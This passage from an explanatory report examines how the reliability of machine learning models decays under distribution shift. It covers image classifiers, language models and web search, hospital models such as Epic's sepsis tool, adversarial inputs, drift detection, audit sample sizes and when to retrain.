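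The original figures therefore exaggerate how fragile the networks were, probably by a factor of two or more. The correction for unclear pictures matters less to someone using a network, though. If customers send in blurrier photos than the developers tested, the network will fail more often, even if the blur explains the failures.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar inputs against their accuracy on shifted ones. For many kinds of shift, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and 0.984 for satellite images taken several years after the training images. Old methods that don't use neural networks often fell on the same line. Longer training, a larger network or more data of the same kind moved a model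 along the line but not above it.

The line is straight on a probit scale, which stretches out the region near 100%, so that 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3.1. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v.$$

For the four CIFAR-10 models in the table, $u$ is about 1 and $v$ is about −0.46. If the line continued, a model with two nines on the old test would have 1.5 on the new one, a model with three would have 2.4, and a model with four would have 3.3. Each extra nine would therefore add about 0.9 on the new test, whereas in the table at the start of this section the fourth nine gave almost no benefit. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for such lines, in which each picture has a level of difficulty, each model has a level of skill, and the shift makes the pictures a bit harder,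 so more skill always helps.

But the best of these models had only 1.8 nines, so nobody knows whether the line continues that far. If one picture in 1,000 were of a kind that ordinary training could never teach a network to recognise, no model could get past three nines, but the points would look just as straight at 98% accuracy.

Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested networks that detect tumours in images of tissue, using samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue made many of the networks less accurate. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

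Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that models that do better on familiar inputs can even do worse on unfamiliar ones when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features.

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 also show that the line, which appears among models ranging from poor to excellent, is little help in predicting how models with nearly the same score will differ on new inputs. A buyer comparing several products that all score about 99.9% therefore has to test them on those inputs.

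### Does broader training data help?

The first models to do clearly better on the rebuilt ImageNet test than their original ImageNet scores predicted had trained on much more varied pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Its accuracy fell 6 points on the rebuilt test, while most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of its robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. Both ended up close to the ordinary line, so learning from language had not made CLIP more robust. The size of the dataset alone couldn't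 explain the robustness either, because earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset of the same data leaves a model on the same line. They concluded that the main cause was the variety of the images, and that captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use images that nobody had sorted into categories.

This left open whether CLIP had learned to handle unfamiliar pictures or had simply seen similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for copies of test pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. Of the sketches in one test, 3.1% had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates, but 35% of those with no close match.

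The researchers then removed every training image that resembled a test image more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and retrained CLIP. It did worse on some tests, but its overall accuracy stayed high, so near-copies were not the main reason for its success.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), researchers trained CLIP on about 57 million natural photos, leaving out all drawings, paintings and other renditions. This model did much worse on renditions than a version trained on the same number of images that included some renditions.

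These results make sense together if CLIP can learn from some drawings how to interpret quite different ones, but can't learn nearly as much about drawings from photos. If so, broader data would help the model in the example at the start of this section mostly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, and less by lowering the 30% failure rate on inputs that are still unfamiliar. Cutting the unfamiliar share from 2% to 0.2% would bring the model back from 2.2 nines to 2.8.

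### Altered questions and current models

Today's leading models trained on far more varied data than CLIP did. Their developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders can rarely be sure that a question is new to a model. Researchers can instead take a question that people find easy and change its details.

Kelly and colleagues did this for *Humanity's First Exam*, keeping only variants that at least one of seven models got wrong. They found four such variants for all but six of their 321 candidate questions, so a question known to cause failures in models from mid-2026 usually had close variants that did too. However, variants could qualify easily, because each model made four attempts, giving a variant 28 chances to cause a failure. If the models had each been right 97.5% of the time, about half of all variants would have qualified by chance.

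Models that gave textbook solutions to altered riddles seem to have used a shortcut. They relied on the resemblance to a familiar riddle, which nearly always led to the right answer in training. The failures on Kim and colleagues' juggling problem are harder to explain as shortcuts, because most of them came from versions with one particular fraction, and that fraction was an ordinary one.

Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents suggest that current models handle new formats better than new wording. The evidence on new subjects is weaker. Zhao cites GPT-4o's very different scores on two sets of reading questions, but that model is now old, and one set may simply have been harder.

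### Is there a sharp boundary?

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) disputes the common description of neural networks as brittle, meaning that they work well within certain limits and break outside them. The best image classifiers of the time failed far more often than safety standards allow even within their limits, and accuracy mostly fell gradually outside them.

Lohn tested five image-recognition networks on 1,000 ImageNet photos degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked-out patches, at ten levels of severity. Accuracy usually declined step by step as the damage increased, though some declines were steeper than others. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Two networks were relatively unaffected by changes in brightness, while another two were less affected by noise.

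Lohn concludes that testers should estimate how often and how far inputs will depart from the training data, and then measure accuracy at each distance. This is more informative than a single list of approved conditions. But failures can multiply quickly even when accuracy falls gradually. A drop from 99.9% to 99% would hardly be visible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but it means ten times as many failures. ResNet-50, one of Lohn's five networks, gets only about three quarters of undamaged photos right, so the experiment can't show how quickly accuracy would fall in a system that starts at 99.9%.

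### Do people cope better?

Lohn compared people with Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser, using its developers' published results, but didn't test people on the damaged photos. The table gives the share of words that people and Deep Speech 2 each got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reading | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
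| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |

The software made 4.2 times as many errors on recordings with background noise as on clear reading, and the people made 2.0 times as many. Accuracy didn't collapse for either on the harder recordings. The software may have had an advantage, because its training data could have included similar accents and noise.

Shankar and colleagues provide stronger evidence from the rebuilt ImageNet test. Five of the researchers spent months learning the 1,000 categories, then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures in random order. Each person's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between the two sets, while the best model fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. On inanimate objects, which don't require telling similar dog breeds apart, the best person was more than 99% accurate on both sets, while the best network fell from 95% to 89%.

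With 1,000 pictures in each set, a change of one or two percentage points in a person's true accuracy could have gone undetected, but all five people's accuracy was similarly steady. Three of them had seen the test pictures more than six months earlier, but the switch between sets affected the other two no more than it affected them.

People take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues compare the networks to a student who memorises a textbook and does well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. People also recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but they are much better than networks at recognising it when those surroundings are missing.

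These comparisons may still overstate people's advantage, because researchers tend to choose changes that people consider trivial and then test whether they affect networks. When people find the change difficult, their advantage can nearly disappear. Indian accents multiplied the listeners' errors by 3.8 and the software's by 4.4.

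## How often do inputs change in use, and how fast does accuracy fall?

Researchers chose most of the changes described so far, from pixelated photos to reworded riddles. In everyday use, inputs change as time passes, when an owner moves a system to a new place or replaces its equipment or software, when the system alters its own data, and when opponents look for its weak points. Measured losses vary too much to give a single rate of decay. One hospital model showed no loss over more than five months, while a chest X-ray model lost a full nine of reliability when researchers tried it on patients from other countries.

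### Do most models decay with time?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported that models got worse over time in 91% of the cases they studied. They paired four kinds of model, one of them a neural network, with 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, delays at hospitals and airports, and share prices. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained the model on a year of records, measured its mean squared error then and again on records from a later date, and divided the later error by the earlier one.

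The 91% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how much the error had to grow to count as decay. Its examples of "gradual" decay include a hospital model and a weather model whose errors hardly changed for several years. Other models did fail badly. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a linear model remained accurate throughout.

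In a separate calculation, Vela and colleagues stopped counting a model as accurate once its mean squared error had doubled. That doubling can lower reliability by more than one nine. Suppose a prediction succeeds if it lands within some tolerance, the errors follow a bell curve, and 99.9% of predictions succeed, which is three nines. Doubling the mean squared error makes the typical error 1.41 times as large, so 2% of predictions miss the tolerance and the model falls to 1.7 nines.

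Vela and colleagues argue that this ageing is separate from drift because it occurred in data without abrupt changes. But a model with fixed weights can get worse only if its inputs or the right answers change, so it seems more likely that the changes were too subtle to notice. For example, errors in predicting flight delays rose and fell with the time of year, although the delays themselves showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

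*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks on older data and tested them on newer data. The table shows four of its six tasks.

| Task | Training years | Test years | Failure rate, training years | Failure rate, test years | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling male from female pupils in yearbook photos | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 2.0% | 20.5% | 1.7 to 0.7 |
| Sorting news headlines by topic | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 20.6% | 29.6% | 0.7 to 0.5 |
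| Predicting which patients will return to hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 27.0% | 38.7% | 0.6 to 0.4 |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 41.9% | 45.9% | 0.4 to 0.3 |

The yearbook network lost the most accuracy, as fashions and social norms changed, but the decline was not steady. The network was more accurate on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

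These results show how large the losses can be but not how common they are, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They rejected a rainfall dataset on which a network trained on data from October to April was right 46.1% of the time from May to August, while one trained on a mix of both periods did hardly better, at 47.6%. Comparing two networks in this way is also a good check for decay, since accuracy can fall simply because the later cases are harder.

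### Language models and recent facts

A language model's built-in knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. *Re-Search* (November 2026) lists cutoffs of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4, so both models were more than a year out of date at the time of the study. *TiEBe* (2025) tested older models on notable world events. Their accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but fell for events from 2023 to 2025, in line with their cutoffs. Most also declined to answer more often about the later period, which is safer than guessing.

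Searching the web makes up for most of the missing knowledge. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly. With search, it answered 93.5% correctly, or 1.2 nines, not counting the questions it declined.

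Every one of those facts had changed, which is far from typical of the facts people ask about. If Luna made no other mistakes, its accuracy without search would drop below 99.9% once one question in 770 was about a changed fact. With search, it could stay at 99.9% until about one question in 65 was about a changed fact.

Many of the remaining errors came from superficial searching. Across seven model set-ups given the same search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model read only the short previews, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. In one case, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal five months after Enrique Lores had taken over, without opening any of its 18 search results. A model can still give an outdated answer when it has the right page. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrongly named a player's old club, the new club often ranked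 higher partway through the model's computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

Search helps less with harder questions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing subjects. Previous researchers had written many of the questions to defeat leading models. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it. The two leading models often found the evidence they needed, but conflicting documents then led them to a wrong answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at declining those that don't.

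Answer keys also go out of date as facts change. When Hu and colleagues checked the models' apparent mistakes by hand, they found that some of the reference answers were wrong, and in 76% of those cases the true answer had changed since the key was written. A model that gives the new answer is then marked wrong, so its measured accuracy can fall even when its real accuracy rises.

### Do models also lose skill?

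A model can lack information about recent events and still reason just as well. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on papers published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. Three models were also asked to fill in words removed from the abstracts of some of the papers. They scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts published after their cutoffs, probably because they had memorised parts of the older ones.

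Newer models show larger drops on puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models' accuracy on puzzles posted online in 2020 or earlier with their accuracy on puzzles posted after the models' cutoffs. Accuracy on the later puzzles was 6 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5, 10 points lower for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24 points lower for Grok 4.7. Only 56 puzzles were recent enough for the comparison, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error. The recent puzzles may be harder. Or the models may have seen some of the older puzzles in training, in which case their scores on those were too high and they haven't lost any skill.

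Language models seem to get worse at predicting the news as their knowledge ages. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated questions from each day's articles between January 2020 and December 2024. Over that period, accuracy fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Part of the decline comes from losing hindsight, because a model trained on text from 2023 may already know what happened in 2020. Supplying recent articles improved the predictions but did not stop the decline. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that models also get worse at predicting ordinary text the further it is from their training year, especially if it is later.

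### Moving to a new hospital

A new hospital can bring different patients, scanners and record-keeping all at once. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of models that read medical images, found 77 studies that reported performance on both the original data and data from elsewhere. Performance fell by 6% on average, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. The results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss.

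Even a small drop in accuracy can remove most of an accurate model's reliability. The table gives results from another review, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, and from *NeuroPlast*, which tested two image classifiers on new data without retraining them.

| Task | Source of the new data | Failure rate, original data | Failure rate, new data | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting Parkinson's from brain waves (Bunterngchit's model) | Iowa | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.5 to 3.0 |
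| Detecting Parkinson's from brain waves (Mukherjee's model) | Iowa | 0.6% | 4.7% | 2.2 to 1.3 |
| Detecting Parkinson's from brain scans | Jammu, India | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays | Qatar and Bangladesh | 2.1% | 20.5% | 1.7 to 0.7 |
| Classifying skin lesions | Barcelona | 18.3% | 34.8% | 0.7 to 0.5 |

Both brain-wave models were tested on data from Iowa, but one improved and the other made almost eight times as many mistakes. How much accuracy falls therefore depends on the model as well as the new location. The 99.9% accuracy also calls for caution, because demonstrating it takes about 3,000 independent cases, and medical studies of this kind rarely include that many people.

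The chest X-ray model was trained on images from a group of children in Guangzhou. On the new images, it still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 41% of the healthy ones. Its AUC (area under the curve) was about 0.95, which means that, given one image of each kind, it would rate the pneumonia image as more suspicious about 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The model could therefore still tell the two apart quite well, and a stricter threshold would probably have prevented many of the false alarms. The skin model had a worse problem, catching only 18.6% of melanomas in Barcelona, down from 45.2% in its original data.

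Training on data from many hospitals can prevent much of this drop in accuracy. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes ultrasound models trained on 17,119 images from 20 centres in eight countries. The models worked well across centres, scanners and age groups, and outperformed expert examiners.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used logistic regression, an older and simpler method than neural networks, but had the same problem when moved between hospitals.

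In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model had missed two thirds of their hospital's sepsis patients (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from later tests of the model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

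Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system could tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, versus 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

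Differences between hospitals remained even after local tuning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

Changing how performance is measured can affect a model's score as much as changing hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same patients and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is almost as wide as the spread across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. At Emory, Wong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.90 when they scored each visit once, but 0.76 when they scored every prediction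 the model made during a stay.

Dutta and colleagues also calculated performance for each week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. This is good evidence that a model can remain stable for several months, but the study was too short to reveal a yearly cycle or a gradual change in treatment.

### New equipment and software

The hospital comparisons rarely show how much of a loss comes from equipment, because the patients also change. A successful test on old records may not predict how a system will behave on live data. Google's breast-screening system caught 54.1% of cancers in a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a live trial at 12 sites then revealed a distribution shift, and that the system needed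 a new threshold.

 The trial covered 9,266 cases and did not affect anyone's care, so the breast-screening researchers could find the problem before it harmed patients.

Changes in software can alter a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with another company's search tools than with OpenAI's. A similar change had little effect on GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on open questions, which was 93.5% with OpenAI's built-in search and 91.8% when Walters and colleagues gave it a fixed set of results and their own tools. The change did affect how often it opened pages. In the cases where it searched, it answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time with the built-in search, compared with 9.9% in the setup used by Walters and colleagues.

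### When a system changes its own data

A system can also cause the shift itself. Google once used people's searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Yao and colleagues recount that the model worked remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice as much flu as there was. David Lazer and colleagues argued in 2014 that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible. The search engine had begun suggesting related health searches, which probably led people to make more of the searches that the model treated as signs of flu.

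Sepsis alerts could distort the data used to measure their accuracy in two opposite ways. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had a laboratory culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet this definition, which makes the alert look correct. If the antibiotics work before any organs fail, the alert looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues saw no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new alerts began, but the two effects could have cancelled out. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from doctors.

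### When someone chooses the inputs

A failure rate measured on random inputs says little about how a system will do against an opponent. A rare input adds very little to the average failure rate, but an opponent who finds the system's worst input can use it every time. If $e(x)$ is again how often the system gets input $x$ wrong, the failure rate becomes

$$p_{\text{opponent}} = \max_x e(x).$$

If a system always fails on even one input, this rate is 100%, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

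A spammer with a copy of a spam filter that stops 99.9% of unwanted messages can try different wordings until one gets through. If each wording has an independent one-in-1,000 chance, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The spammer can then send that message to a million people, and the filter will miss nearly every copy until someone updates it. Better reliability on random messages makes the search longer, but a computer can make 3,000 attempts very quickly.

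The game of Go provides an extreme example. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was bad at ordinary Go. One of its tricks was to let KataGo surround a group of stones, then surround KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo responded too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Even a very large number of games against ordinary opponents probably wouldn't have revealed this weakness. Researchers reported in 2024 that training KataGo against known attacks helped against those attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat it.

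Malware detectors face opponents who keep changing their programs to avoid detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined three Android malware detectors using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Published detectors had reached 0.99 on the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Pendlebury and colleagues argue that such scores are often too high because researchers trained detectors on apps newer than those in the test. These detectors had learned from malware that didn't yet exist when the older apps appeared.

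An unrealistically high share of malware in the test can also inflate the score. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. If half the apps in the test are malware, its F1 score is 0.99. If one app in ten is malware, the score is 0.95, and if one in 100 is, the score is 0.66, because half of the alarms are false. The detector's error rates are the same in all three cases, so a falling F1 score doesn't prove that attackers have found a way to evade it.

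Testing a detector on apps in the order they appeared shows whether it can cope with new malware. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even detectors retrained on recent examples may not perform consistently over time.

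## What upkeep keeps reliability from decaying?

Keeping a network reliable takes regular checks and corrections for as long as it is in use. Suppose an insurer has a network that sorts 100,000 letters a day and sends 0.1% of them to the wrong department. Each week, engineers compare the latest letters with older ones, and staff read a random sample to count the mistakes. If mistakes have increased, the engineers find the cause, correct it and retest the system. They then try the new version on a small share of the letters before using it for all, and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back to it.

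### Watching the inputs

Drift tests compare recent inputs with older ones, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several such tests on pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, which they altered by adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one category. The best test checked whether the probabilities that a trained network gave to each category were distributed in the same way for old and new pictures.

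With 1,000 new pictures, this test detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. When a shift affected 10% of the pictures, the test detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 pictures and 66% with 10,000. Missing such partial shifts is a serious weakness for a system with three nines, which can lose most of a nine when only 2% of its inputs become unfamiliar.

Drift tests also raise alarms about harmless changes. They detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference did not noticeably reduce the network's accuracy. With enough data, a test can detect almost any difference, however trivial. Even if nothing changes, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 alarms a year.

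A test that uses only inputs can't detect a pure concept shift. If the insurer merges two departments, the letters look the same as before, but many of them should now go to a different department.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can also try to estimate a network's new failure rate from its confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set a confidence threshold using old cases with known answers. If the network got 10% of those cases wrong, they chose the threshold so that 10% of the cases fell below it. If 15% of new cases fall below that threshold, the estimated failure rate is 15%.

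The estimates were typically off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, but by about 7 to 18 points when familiar categories contained new kinds of animal or object. This is accurate enough to detect a collapse, but even an error of 0.4 points is four times the failure rate of a system that is 99.9% reliable.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose a program diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. Normally 10% of a clinic's patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of those with flu and 10% of the rest, so 18% of all patients have a fever and the program misdiagnoses 10%. One week, 34% have a fever. If flu has spread to 30% of patients, the program is still wrong 10% of the time. But if another clinic has started sending over its feverish patients, only half of whom have flu, the program is wrong 18% of the time. The program's inputs are the same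 in both cases, so the true error rate can't be determined from them.

More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulated shifts in which the right answers changed, and every estimator it tested became more biased as the change grew. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that models may agree more often after a shift even though they are consistently wrong.

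### What an audit costs

Someone therefore has to check a sample of outputs against the right answers. The table shows how many they need to check for an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has tripled, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Rise in failure rate | Cases to check | Time at one minute per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
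| 0.01% to 0.03% | 30,000 | 500 hours |

In the middle row, a sample of 3,000 contains an average of three mistakes at the old rate and nine at the new one. An owner who investigates whenever there are seven or more will catch the tripling about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. Each additional nine of reliability requires a sample ten times as large, because the sample has to contain about the same number of mistakes. Detecting a smaller change also takes a larger sample, about 9,000 cases for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

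A small daily audit also takes longer to produce a result. If the insurer checks 100 letters a day, it needs a month to check 3,000. If the failure rate has tripled, the network missorts about 6,000 extra letters in that month.

Auditors can save a lot of work by checking the most unusual cases first. Suppose 2% of the letters are now of an unfamiliar kind and the network gets 30% of those wrong, so the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. Engineers would need to check about 600 random letters to discover this. If they can pick out the unfamiliar letters, checking ten of them gives a 97% chance of finding a mistake. *Failing Loudly* suggests training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then labelling those it most confidently identifies as new. In its experiments, the number of labels needed was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the number of new pictures. This method shows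 whether a shift is harmful, but the owner still needs a random sample to measure the overall failure rate and to detect a concept shift among familiar letters.

A language model can do some of the checking if the owner corrects for its mistakes. If it flags a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and flags a share $f$ of all answers, the failure rate is

$$p = \frac{f-a}{b-a}.$$

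*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this kind of correction remains unbiased when the system's accuracy changes, while most alternatives don't. However, $a$ and $b$ must stay the same, and at 99.9% reliability even a tiny change in $a$ matters. Suppose the judge flags 1% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If it begins to flag 1.1% of right answers and the correction still uses 1%, a true failure rate of 0.1% will be estimated as 0.21%.

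Having a person read whatever the judge flags is safer. Out of 100,000 letters, this judge would flag about 1,090, including 90 of the 100 that the network missorted. A person could then find most of the mistakes by reading about 1% of the letters, but would miss the ten that the judge didn't flag.

### Finding the cause

A higher failure rate doesn't always mean the network needs retraining. The insurer may have new customers who write different letters, or a scanner may have started cutting off the edge of each page. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that population changes and data faults like these can happen together, while most methods for estimating performance make strong assumptions about the source of a change. If the engineers retrain on badly scanned letters, the network may learn to cope with a fault that someone will soon repair.

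Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers regularly run the network on a fixed set of "sentinel" cases and watch for errors. If an unchanged network starts to fail on cases it used to get right, the fault is probably in the software or equipment around it. They also recommend adopting a failure-reporting system used in other industries, in which engineers record each failure, its cause and the repair, then compare failure rates before and after the repair.

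Sometimes the repair is simple. In one example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Removing the old document would prevent this without any change to the model.

### When to retrain

Retraining is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents cost more than the retraining itself. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the two costs. If $c$ is the cost of retraining, $R$ the number of times the owner retrains, $e$ the cost of a mistake, $N$ the number of cases per month and $p_t$ the failure rate in month $t$, the total is

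$$cR + eN\sum_t p_t.$$

The insurer handles about three million letters a month. If retraining costs $30,000 and each missorted letter costs $5, a retraining that lowers the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.1% pays for itself in a month. One that lowers it from 0.03% to 0.01% takes ten months to do so. Retraining therefore becomes harder to justify as reliability rises, unless mistakes are very expensive.

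The hard part is predicting $p_t$. Regol and colleagues forecast it from the performance of earlier versions and retrain only when the expected benefit is large enough. Their method beat the alternatives on seven datasets. They criticise the common practice of retraining whenever a drift test raises an alarm, which works well when retraining takes few resources but triggers it far too often when it takes many.

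Retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than waiting for an alarm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated data streams in which the right answers changed halfway through, and allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for models that were not updated between retrainings.

| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
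|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test found a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often used up its retrainings on random runs of mistakes before anything had changed. The statistical test triggered retraining less readily but tended to miss gradual changes. When the right answers kept switching back and forth, the threshold did slightly better than the schedule, though this could be chance. A schedule can also fail if retraining is slow. When training and releasing a model took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every second retraining.

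The models in this test were simple linear ones that received the right answer immediately after every prediction, and even the best had less than one nine of reliability. At three nines, an error threshold would have even fewer mistakes to work with, because 1,000 cases contain only one on average. Retraining on a schedule, with extra retraining after a large, confirmed rise in errors, seems a sensible compromise. Dasari suggests studying such a combination but didn't test one.

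### Repairs that cause new failures

Retraining can make a network worse at things it used to do well, because learning from new examples changes the same weights that store what it learned from old ones. If the insurer retrains its network only on this month's letters, the network may get worse at rare kinds of letters that didn't arrive this month. Engineers usually guard against this by mixing old examples with the new ones.

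When there are few new examples, it may be better not to retrain the network. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that retraining on a small sample can add errors even when nothing has changed. It proposes keeping the old model and training a second one to predict when the old one is right, which is an easier task. The owner could then pass the doubtful cases to a person.

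Training a network on its own outputs can also make it less reliable. If the insurer uses letters sorted by the current network as correct examples, the next version will be taught every unnoticed mistake as a right answer. Rare cases can also disappear. If a language model writes 10,000 training examples for its successor, and one kind of text makes up one in 10,000 of what it writes, there is a 37% chance that none of the examples will be of that kind. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare content first, and a system needs to handle rare cases to reach its later nines. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevents this loss.

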